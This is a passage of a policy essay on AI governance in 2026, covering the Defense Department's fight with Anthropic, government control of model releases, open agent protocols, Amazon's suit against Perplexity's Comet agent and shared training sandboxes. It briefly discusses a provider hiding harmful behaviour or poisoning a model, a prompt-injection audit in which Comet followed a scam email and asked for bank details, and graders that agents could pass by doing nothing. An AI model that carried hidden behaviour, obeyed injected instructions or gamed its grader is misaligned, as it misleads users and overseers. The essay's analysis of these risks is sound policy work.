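The formal designation followed on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. Yet the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, while government lawyers were defending the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work, according to news reports that the court cited.

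Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had invoked two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary and so did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Its lawyers no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and instead argued that the company might poison a future version.

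The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

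On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

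For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's ruling bars the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors.

### How long replacement took

By September 10, a little over six months after Hegseth's order, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers, Michael told reporters. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael claimed that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

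Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as painless. Even so, it is good evidence that a large military can replace a frontier model within about half a year if competitors have comparable ones. Replacement would take longer if the remaining suppliers had much weaker models or also declined the work.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind the frontier. The department now uses several models, which protects it against one company's refusal but not against limits that all the companies share.

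A government can also have a capable model and still lack a good agent, because its own platform limits what the model can do. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which had no API access and did not let the official build agents or connect the model to email.

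### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The best argument for his position is that voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain a defence secretary, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. A company can also change its terms, or interpret them in ways a commander did not expect. If commanders had to call a supplier for permission during an operation, the delay could lead to deaths.

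*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, by Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a moderate version of this case. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

Amodei defended the refusal partly on technical grounds. He told Michael that the proposed limits were based on how Anthropic's models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess military operations. An aircraft manufacturer does something similar when it sets a maximum speed. But this argument should no longer apply if a later model becomes reliable enough, and a government may reasonably want to test reliability for itself.

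The argument about surveillance does not depend on the model's quality. AI can assemble purchases, locations and messages into a profile of every citizen, more cheaply and quickly than legislators foresaw. "All lawful uses" could therefore include uses that no legislature has debated. The officials who want to use a model this way are often the first to decide whether it is lawful, and they may do so in secret. A supplier's refusal may then be one of the few checks from outside the government.

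When a supplier has several strong competitors, its refusal does not stop the government from doing anything, as the department's move to other models showed, but a refusal by the only company with a sufficiently capable model would be close to a veto. Concentration among providers therefore strengthens the government's complaint. But the government is also a very powerful customer. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and few smaller companies could risk a similar ban by refusing.

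On balance, a supplier should be free to refuse a use openly and in advance, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere. The boycott went well beyond buying elsewhere. Hidden limits are different because a commander cannot plan around them, so the department has good reason to test every new version. Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses with a law that applies to every supplier.

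### How Washington gained a say over releases

Before 2026, the US government had little formal power over when companies released their models. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", as Duque (2026) reports in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that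 the order could not lawfully have imposed one because it cites no statute authorizing one.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted model on which Fable was based. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the country. Americans lost access too, probably because a provider that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut everyone out. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

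The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer objects that the government applied no formal test or published threshold, and notes that the earlier fight with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

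OpenAI restricted access to its next release before launch, so the government did not need to withdraw anything. On June 26, the company confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It did this under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On paper, a developer can still decline to take part, but after June 12 it had to consider that the government might pull its model days after customers had started using it. Two cases in a month are weak evidence of a settled system, and outsiders cannot check how it works. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish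 it, according to the Center.

There is a reasonable case for some review before release, since a government that waits until after launch can act only by disrupting customers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests a lighter version in which companies give CAISI access to models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. It warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The danger is greater when the rules are secret, because a company that loses market access cannot show that officials treated it differently from its rivals.

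### What other states stand to lose

Other governments that use American AI depend on both the company that provides it and the US government. They can protect themselves against one company refusing service by using several, as the Defense Department now does. This helps much less if the US government cuts off access, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to the same export laws.

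The events of June show how little warning a foreign customer might get. The damage was probably small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. But if the US government withdrew a model that a foreign tax office had relied on for two years, the office would have to find a substitute, rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests while work piled up. A sensible precaution is to keep a second model tested and ready, either from a provider in another country or with downloadable weights.

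Foreign customers may also receive a weaker product. Nvidia, for example, designed the slower H20 chip so that it could sell to China under American export limits. Among AI models, Claude Gov already permits work that the commercial Claude may refuse. An ally that could buy only the commercial version might have the same trouble as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and less influence over Anthropic to get it fixed.

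Delaying an ally's access would have a similar effect. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind, about the middle of the measured range. If an ally gets each new American model two months late, that model is only four months ahead of what the ally could download, and with a six-month delay it has no advantage. This is one way limits on American releases could help Chinese developers win foreign customers, a result Stratfor warns about.

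A government that runs a Chinese open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers does not need anyone's permission for a particular use, beyond what the licence requires, and Beijing cannot recall its copy. Access to future versions is less certain, because Moonshot could stop publishing weights or the Chinese government could make it stop.

The main worry is that a provider could hide harmful behaviour in a model. The Defense Department feared that Anthropic could do this in an update, although it offered no evidence that Anthropic planned to. The fear is more reasonable when the model comes from a company under a rival state's authority. Testing can find some hidden behaviour but cannot prove that there is none. A government could reduce the risk by using Chinese models for translation or routine paperwork and keeping them away from weapons and secret files.

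Governments that use open-weight models still depend on chips, most of which are designed by American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped advanced chip exports to most countries, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, but a later administration could issue a similar one.

### What governments have bought and built

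The United States has mostly bought its access to advanced AI. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That August, the civilian government's purchasing agency agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. These contracts gave the government some choice of provider, but the Anthropic deal did not protect either side once they disagreed about the terms.

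Other governments have put more money into computing power:

- Canada set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars (about US$1.5 billion) in its April 2024 budget, mainly for public and private AI computing.
- India approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years in March 2024, for shared processors, datasets and Indian models.
- The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €20 billion for a few very large AI data centres, using both public and private money.

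These sums are small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on research computing in 2026. Canada and India cannot match that, but they don't need to if their aim is to run and adapt open-weight models when a foreign service becomes unavailable. Capacity for that purpose is better measured by how many essential tasks a country can keep running on its own computers. Some states also support publicly built models, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

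### The case for nationalisation

Nationalising AI companies, by taking ownership or full control of them, would directly address the first two questions. A state that owned the developer would not have to negotiate over permitted uses or worry that the company might stop supplying it. Supporters can also argue that private shareholders should not own a technology with such military importance, and that the state could direct the profits and the best models towards public needs.

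US law would make it difficult for the government to take over an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, so buying even one leading company could cost more than half of a year's defence budget. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct some of a company's work without owning it, which would cost less, but nobody has tested in court whether the Act could be used to force a company to remove a model's limits.

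The more serious objection is that nationalisation would concentrate power further. At present, a president who wants to use AI for mass surveillance needs a company to supply a suitable model, and the company can refuse, speak publicly or sue. Anthropic did all three, which led to Judge Lin's ruling. If the state owned the developer, the president could replace executives who objected. Staff could still resign or leak, but if the government had taken over the whole industry, they would have no rival American developer to join.

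Merging the leading companies would also make replacement harder. The Defense Department could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models ready. A single national developer might fall behind with no other developer to replace it, the danger Michael saw in relying on one model. Allied governments would be worse off too, because every American model would come from a government that could cut off their access.

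Nationalisation would be easier to defend if one company had an unreleased model that no one else could come close to matching, because competition could not then check its executives' power. But a government that took over the model would add that power to its army and police. It would be better, before taking ownership, to require independent testing, give several public bodies access to the model and have Congress set limits on its use that bind both the president and the company.

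## Open interfaces

A government can limit the leading AI companies' control over access without owning them. It can require these companies, or the platforms on which agents act, to connect with outside software on equal terms.

An *open interface* is a published way for outside software to connect to a model, tool or platform on equal terms. People use the phrase for four different things, and each removes a different bottleneck.

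| Open interface | Who has to open up | Bottleneck it removes | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's API on equal terms | The model's provider | The provider can favour its own applications | The model, which outsiders still have to rent |
| Shared protocols for tools and agents | Makers of tools and agents | Every pair of products needs its own connector | A company's decision whether to connect at all |
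| A user's right to have an agent of their choice act on a platform | The platform | The platform can shut out rival agents | The agent, which may serve its maker more than its user |
| The right to move one's history and memory | The agent's provider | A new agent knows nothing about its user | Anything the old agent stored in a form others cannot read |

### Equal access to models

Most companies that sell AI applications pay another company for access to the underlying model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total. Nine in ten start-ups in Y Combinator's summer 2025 programme were built around AI, and nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These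 three suppliers also sell applications, so they compete with their own customers.

In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival might own. Few firms want to supply a competitor that might also train its own models on what it buys, but Windsurf's customers lost a model they were using because of a sale that had not happened. A customer can lose a model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, though one case cannot show how often providers do this.

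Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service, like the older duties on railways and telephone companies. Under it, providers could not cut off customers for competing with them or use customers' data to build copycat products.

Such a rule would also have to cover the provider's own applications. Suppose a coding task costs a provider $2 in compute and the API price is $5. An outside developer must charge more than $5 to make a profit, while the provider can sell the task through its own agent for $4 and keep $2. A regulator who compared only outside customers would find nothing wrong, because they all pay the same price. A better test is whether the provider's own agent would still make money if it had to pay the API price, and here it would lose $1 per task.

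Equal prices also help little if the provider's own agent gets a new model three months early or keeps running at full speed during a shortage. The rule would need to cover release dates and usage limits too. It would be hard to extend to models that a provider keeps for research and never sells.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues for setting such duties in advance, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one abuse at a time. That seems right for start-ups, which may run out of money before a court rules. The article also favours rules for chips and cloud computing, where a few companies dominate and equal access to models would not change that.

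### One request through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. Connecting 20 agents to 500 tools would take 10,000 connectors (20 × 500) without a common format, but only 520 with one, because each agent and tool needs a single connector. Small developers gain most, because they could not write 500 connectors themselves.

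Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some old drafts from an online storage service. The service runs an MCP server, a program that offers its functions to agents. Under the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on July 28, the request goes as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The agent's harness asks the server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, purpose and required inputs, and states how long the harness may reuse the list.
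2. **Choice.** The harness shows the list to the model along with the user's request. The model asks to use the deletion tool on three files.
3. **Request.** The harness sends the server a message with the protocol version, the tool's name, the three file names, and the name and version of the agent's software. It attaches a token, which proves that the user has let this software into the account.
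4. **Confirmation.** The server replies that it needs an answer first: should it delete three files? The harness asks the user, then sends the original request again with the answer attached.
5. **Result.** The server deletes the files and confirms this. The harness adds the confirmation to the text that the model sees next.

MCP standardises the messages between the harness and the server, so the user could switch to another agent without the storage company rewriting anything. But the model that makes the choice in step 2 may be entirely closed. The storage company decides whether to run a server, which functions to offer and which agents may connect. The agent's provider may keep a record of the whole exchange, including the user's answer, and the protocol doesn't require it to share that record with rivals.

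The protocol even makes it easier for a company to block a competitor's agent, because every request includes the name of the agent's software. A developer could supply a false name, but a company could usually recognise a well-known agent easily.

Before July, a harness had to open a session first, and its later messages had to reach a server that had a record of it. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so a company can spread requests across many ordinary machines. If a tool needs to keep track of earlier steps, it gives the model a reference number to send back. The May preview of the release gives the example of a shopping basket, whose number the model includes whenever it adds an item (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project also promised to wait at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it, which helps small teams that cannot keep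 rewriting their software.

MCP is already widely used. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, although automated systems probably account for many of those downloads. Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The code-hosting platform GitHub runs its own MCP server and supported the July version five days before its release (GitHub, 2026).

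### Agents that call other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, does a similar job for agents that hand work to one another. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and gets the result, without needing to know which model or harness did the work. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, developers can sign these cards cryptographically, which makes it harder to impersonate a bank's agent, for example.

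Huawei uses A2A on its phones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei's assistant, Celia, can pass a long task to an agent inside another company's app, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that users can start messages and calls through an assistant. A2A gives Celia access only to apps whose owners agree to take part, as Tencent did with WeChat.

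### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic and Google no longer own the protocols they created. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, took over MCP in December 2025 and A2A on August 17, 2026. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists its top-tier members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A governing board decides on the budget, members and new projects. MCP's existing maintainers still decide how the protocol develops, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

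Five of those eight members sell leading models or agents, so the foundation depends heavily on companies whose power open protocols are meant to limit. These companies would find it hard to take back control of the protocols, since the specifications are public and the members compete with one another. The likelier problem is that they will leave out standards they have little reason to push for, such as one for moving a user's memory to a rival's agent.

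### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. To shop on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. But *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon, and this fact later decided the appeal.

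*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's account of how the dispute began. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet in its store, presenting itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the assistant after Perplexity refused to identify it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

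On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not given Comet permission to use the accounts, even though customers had (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put her order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

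The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read this to mean a person. They regarded the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit is back in the lower court.

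Perplexity's victory was limited. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon may still block Comet by technical means and enforce its terms of service against customers. An earlier case suggests that such enforcement is a serious threat. The data company hiQ won against LinkedIn under the same hacking law in 2022, but then lost over LinkedIn's user agreement, paid $500,000 and accepted a permanent ban. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, points out that the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers exposed to legal claims.

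The ruling also gives developers a legal reason to let the user's own device connect to Amazon. If an agent runs on its provider's servers and logs in from there, that might count as the provider accessing Amazon.

### The platforms' case and the users' case

Amazon has good arguments for controlling which agents enter its store. A web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Kaba cites a security audit in which Comet read an obvious scam email, visited the fake site and asked its user for bank details. If an agent is logged in to a shop with a saved card, an attacker who fools it can spend the user's money. Disguised agents also make fraud harder to detect, because machine-like behaviour may mean that someone has stolen the account.

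Liability for agents' mistakes is also unsettled. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the customer will probably return them to Amazon, which bears the cost of a mistake by software it neither made nor approved. Kaba adds that Comet may miss the best price and does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. In a statement, Amazon compares Comet to food-delivery apps and argues that such services should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

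*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the best-known opposing argument. It distinguishes *platform agents*, which platform companies control and design to serve their own interests, from *agent advocates*, which act only for their users. The paper predicts that platform agents will win by default, because platforms already have the users, the feedback and the records of how people work, and can buy or undercut newcomers. A shopping agent owned by the shop could learn a customer's weaknesses in detail and steer the customer towards whatever earns the shop most. An agent advocate could compare sellers across platforms and deal directly with a seller's own agent.

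Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Access to platforms matters little without public access to computing power and models, because the only agents good enough to use the platforms might come from the same few companies.

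Comet is a doubtful example of an agent advocate. According to Kaba, Perplexity's terms let the company collect users' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for the security of that data. Amazon has an obvious interest in making this point, but the general problem is real, because people can choose their agent freely and still get one that serves someone else's interests.

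Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, because fraud checks and complaints don't work well when nobody knows which software placed an order. But Amazon's terms also restrict agents to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that follows both rules cannot place an order, so developers have a strong incentive to disguise their agents.

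Pattison and colleagues propose that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent should identify itself and say whom it works for, and the platform should publish its policy on agents. Under this proposal, platforms could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Amazon could limit how fast Comet sends requests, or require the customer to confirm large purchases. It could not exclude all outside agents on the grounds that some shop badly, since customers who dislike Comet's choices can stop using it.

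The main weakness in Amazon's comparison with food delivery is Amazon's size. If one restaurant leaves a delivery app, diners order from another, but many sellers and shoppers cannot easily avoid Amazon. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon also sells advertising and has its own AI tools, which it is trying to protect from competition (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A duty to admit agents therefore makes the most sense for very large platforms. Automated traffic could overwhelm a small shop, which has no staff to design special controls.

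### Memory and the harness

An agent that someone has used for years holds information about their clothing sizes, colleagues and preferred style of letter. Kapoor and colleagues expect this information to make an agent harder to leave than a website. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents judged their owners' tastes poorly after talking to them for five minutes, which suggests that a long history could be very valuable.

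Old conversations and lists of saved facts are easy to move between providers as plain text, but the private notes a model makes during a long task are harder to move. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla.ai, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return these notes only in encrypted form. With OpenAI's API, for example, a developer can store the encrypted notes and send them back to OpenAI, but cannot read them or use them with another company's model. A developer who switches providers halfway through a task can pass on a written summary, but the new model has to work out the rest again.

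OpenAI's own figures suggest that these notes can matter a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between turns and automatically condensed long histories. It also used a sixth as many output tokens. The test's organizers don't use such provider-specific settings for their verified scores, so that results stay comparable.

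Mozilla.ai treats this result as evidence of a second kind of lock-in, through the harness. Developers train models by reinforcement learning with a particular set of tools, and the model adapts to those tools. It may make more mistakes in another company's harness, where the editing tool requires a different format. Small differences in error rate add up over a long task. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error, 78% of attempts will succeed, compared with 36% if the chance is 2%. Real agents recover from many of their errors, so the effect should usually be smaller.

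The explanation is plausible, but the ARC-AGI-3 result is poor evidence for it. OpenAI changed how the model's reasoning carried over between turns, and outside developers can use the same features through the API. A neutral harness that stores the encrypted notes and sends them back should therefore get much of the benefit. Its developer would still depend on OpenAI's model, but wouldn't need OpenAI's harness.

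Evidence from coding suggests a smaller effect. When Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 on a public test of software repairs, the model scored about eight points lower than Moonshot had reported. That gap is enough to change a ranking, but it is far smaller than the doubling or tripling that Mozilla.ai describes, and the harness may not be its only cause. Mozilla.ai is also building a product that helps developers avoid this kind of dependence.

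### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring large technology companies to open their interfaces. Its Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' without good reason, must let outside software use the phone features that their own services use, and must let users take their data elsewhere. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that these duties would in principle suit AI models well, but by May 2026 the Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. Google's duties as the owner of Android may help rival agents on phones, but it has no duties under the Act as the provider of Gemini's API.

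The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers and take their data with them. Fees for switching must end in January 2027. Lawmakers wrote these rules for cloud computing, and it is unclear how far they cover a hosted agent. The rules also exempt a provider's trade secrets, which would probably include a model's encrypted reasoning.

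Individuals have an older right under European privacy law to get a copy of personal data they have provided, in a form that other software can read. This should cover what a person typed to an agent, but probably not what the agent inferred about them, which may be more useful.

In the United States, equal treatment by model providers is still a proposal. Ramzanali and Wheeler have each put forward neutrality rules that Congress or a state could adopt. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes it harder to use hacking law against one type of agent, but no platform has to give that agent access.

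### Where the feedback goes

Open interfaces could strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. If a thousand new firms build on one provider's API, the provider collects fees from all of them. Its standard terms may stop it from training on their requests, but it can still see which kinds of application are growing and launch competing versions. This is a good reason to include the ban on copycat products in any equal-treatment law.

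Even so, API providers usually don't receive some of the most valuable feedback, such as the code editor's record of whether a programmer keeps an agent's work. Paying for access to other companies' models helped at least one outsider, Cursor, become a competitor.

A more serious problem is that a right to choose one's agent could move power from several large companies to one. Amazon now sees what people do on Amazon, and an airline sees what they do on its own site. If 60% of people used the same company's agent for everything, that company would see their activity on both sites and on every other platform that had to admit the agent. Comet's screenshots already give Perplexity a view of other companies' stores. To prevent this shift, agents could keep their records on the user's own device or in private storage that the provider cannot read, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

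Portable memory could help either the leader or its rivals. When switching is easy, more users move to whichever agent is best. In the earlier model of the gap between a leader and its rivals, this raises *b*, the number of extra users that each point of quality brings. If *b* doubles from 2 million to 4 million and rivals catch up quickly, the gap still shrinks from 8 points, but to 3.9 after a year instead of 3.1. If they catch up slowly, it grows to 26.6 points instead of 12.9. Portability would still keep users from being stuck with a bad agent, and it would help any rival that built a better one. But it would not by itself narrow the leader's advantage, and it could widen it if rivals had no other way to catch up.

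## Shared sandboxed environments for training and testing

Developers without the leading companies' user base could catch up faster if they had equally good training tasks. A public body could provide some of these tasks by building a realistic copy of a workplace and opening it to every developer. People often call such a copy a sandbox, but the word has other meanings. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that reviewers can learn little from the name about how far to trust results from a sandbox.

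### Three kinds of sandbox

A *training environment* is where an agent practises during reinforcement learning. A *test sandbox* is an isolated setting for measuring what an agent can do. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a public authority supervises a company while it tries out a new product, sometimes with real customers.

| Sandbox | What a small developer gets | What the developer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
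| Training environment | Tasks and graders that it could not afford to create | Computing power and the reactions of real users |
| Test sandbox | A fair comparison with larger rivals, and a safe place to find faults | The means to fix the faults |
| Regulatory sandbox | Legal guidance, protection from some fines, and possibly a trial with real users | Training tasks and computing power |

Training environments and tests can run on the same software. Prime Intellect, a start-up that offers infrastructure for training models, describes both as consisting of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. They differ in what the developer may see, because an agent can practise on training tasks any number of times, but a test is informative only if its tasks are new to the agent.

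A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may not need special software. Singh and colleagues point out that it can help regulators learn and can document how a trial went, but cannot by itself show that a system works or is safe to deploy.

### The EU's regulatory sandboxes

According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), British financial regulators introduced the regulatory sandbox in 2016. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. A company agrees on a plan with the authority running the sandbox, then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time.

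Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, small companies pay nothing to use the sandboxes, except possibly some exceptional costs, and the authority must answer an application within three months. Participation has the same legal effect in every EU country. Under Article 57, as published by Prighter, companies cannot be fined for breaking the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

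Most countries have been slow to set up AI sandboxes. Marcelin cites figures showing that in August 2025 only Spain had a working one, five countries were building one, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox admitted 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience for the guidance on the Act that it published that December.

The original deadline was August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24, 2026, amended the Act. The new deadline is August 2, 2027, according to the October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS).

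Sandboxes may open too late to help companies prepare for the Act's main obligations. The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education apply from December 2, 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to answer applications, a company that applies immediately will have one month left for supervised testing before the rules apply.

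Marcelin also warns that national authorities will have unequal resources and that companies may choose the least strict authority. The EU has taken two steps that could reduce these differences. Article 57 of the EU AI Act now allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to run an EU-level sandbox for some systems. On December 4, 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, including procedures for stopping harmful experiments (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko notes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) that the principles are not binding.

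A place in a regulatory sandbox could save a small developer a good deal in legal fees. It does little to close the capability gap, because the developer brings whatever agent it has already been able to build.

### A copy of a benefits office

A shared training environment addresses that gap more directly. Suppose a government wants better agents for people who claim housing benefit. It could proceed in five steps:

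1. **Specify the workflow.** Staff at the benefits office describe how a claim moves from the first question to the first payment. They also list the mistakes that most often delay a claim or lead to a wrong payment.
2. **Build a safe copy.** Engineers reproduce the office's website, message system and claims database, and fill them with invented people. The copy has no connection to the real office, so a mistaken claim harms nobody.
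3. **Write tasks and graders.** Benefits advisers invent claimants with realistic problems and work out the correct result for each one.
4. **Hold some tasks back.** Of 10,000 tasks, the office might publish 8,000 for training and 1,000 for practice tests, and keep 1,000 secret.
5. **Open the copy to outsiders.** Any developer can train on the published tasks and submit an agent for the secret test. The office publishes the scores.

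The copy could replace privileged feedback at the first step. Cursor's results suggest that watching users is most valuable for choosing what to simulate. If so, a benefits office has similar knowledge from years of failed claims, and it has no commercial reason to withhold it.

One task might concern Ana, an invented tenant who pays $950 a month in rent. In this example, the benefit equals the rent, up to a limit of $900, minus 40% of any monthly income above $1,000. Ana tells the agent that she earns $1,600 a month, but her payslips show $400 a week. That is 400 × 52 ÷ 12 = $1,733 a month, so she should receive 900 − 0.4 × 733 = $607. An agent that accepted her figure would claim $660. Over a year, she would receive $640 too much and might have to return it.

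The grader checks the copy's database after the attempt. It gives a score of 1 if the claim lists the correct income, includes the payslips and was submitted only after Ana approved it, and 0 otherwise.

Invented claimants work better than real records here because the task's author knows their true circumstances. Staff at a real office often know only whether an official accepted a claim. A grader that rewarded acceptance would favour an agent that understated its users' incomes.

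Before publishing a task, the office should check that the correct claim scores 1 and an untouched form scores 0. In some tasks the claimant will not be entitled to anything, so an agent that did nothing would pass. For those tasks, the grader should also require the agent to tell the claimant why they are not entitled.

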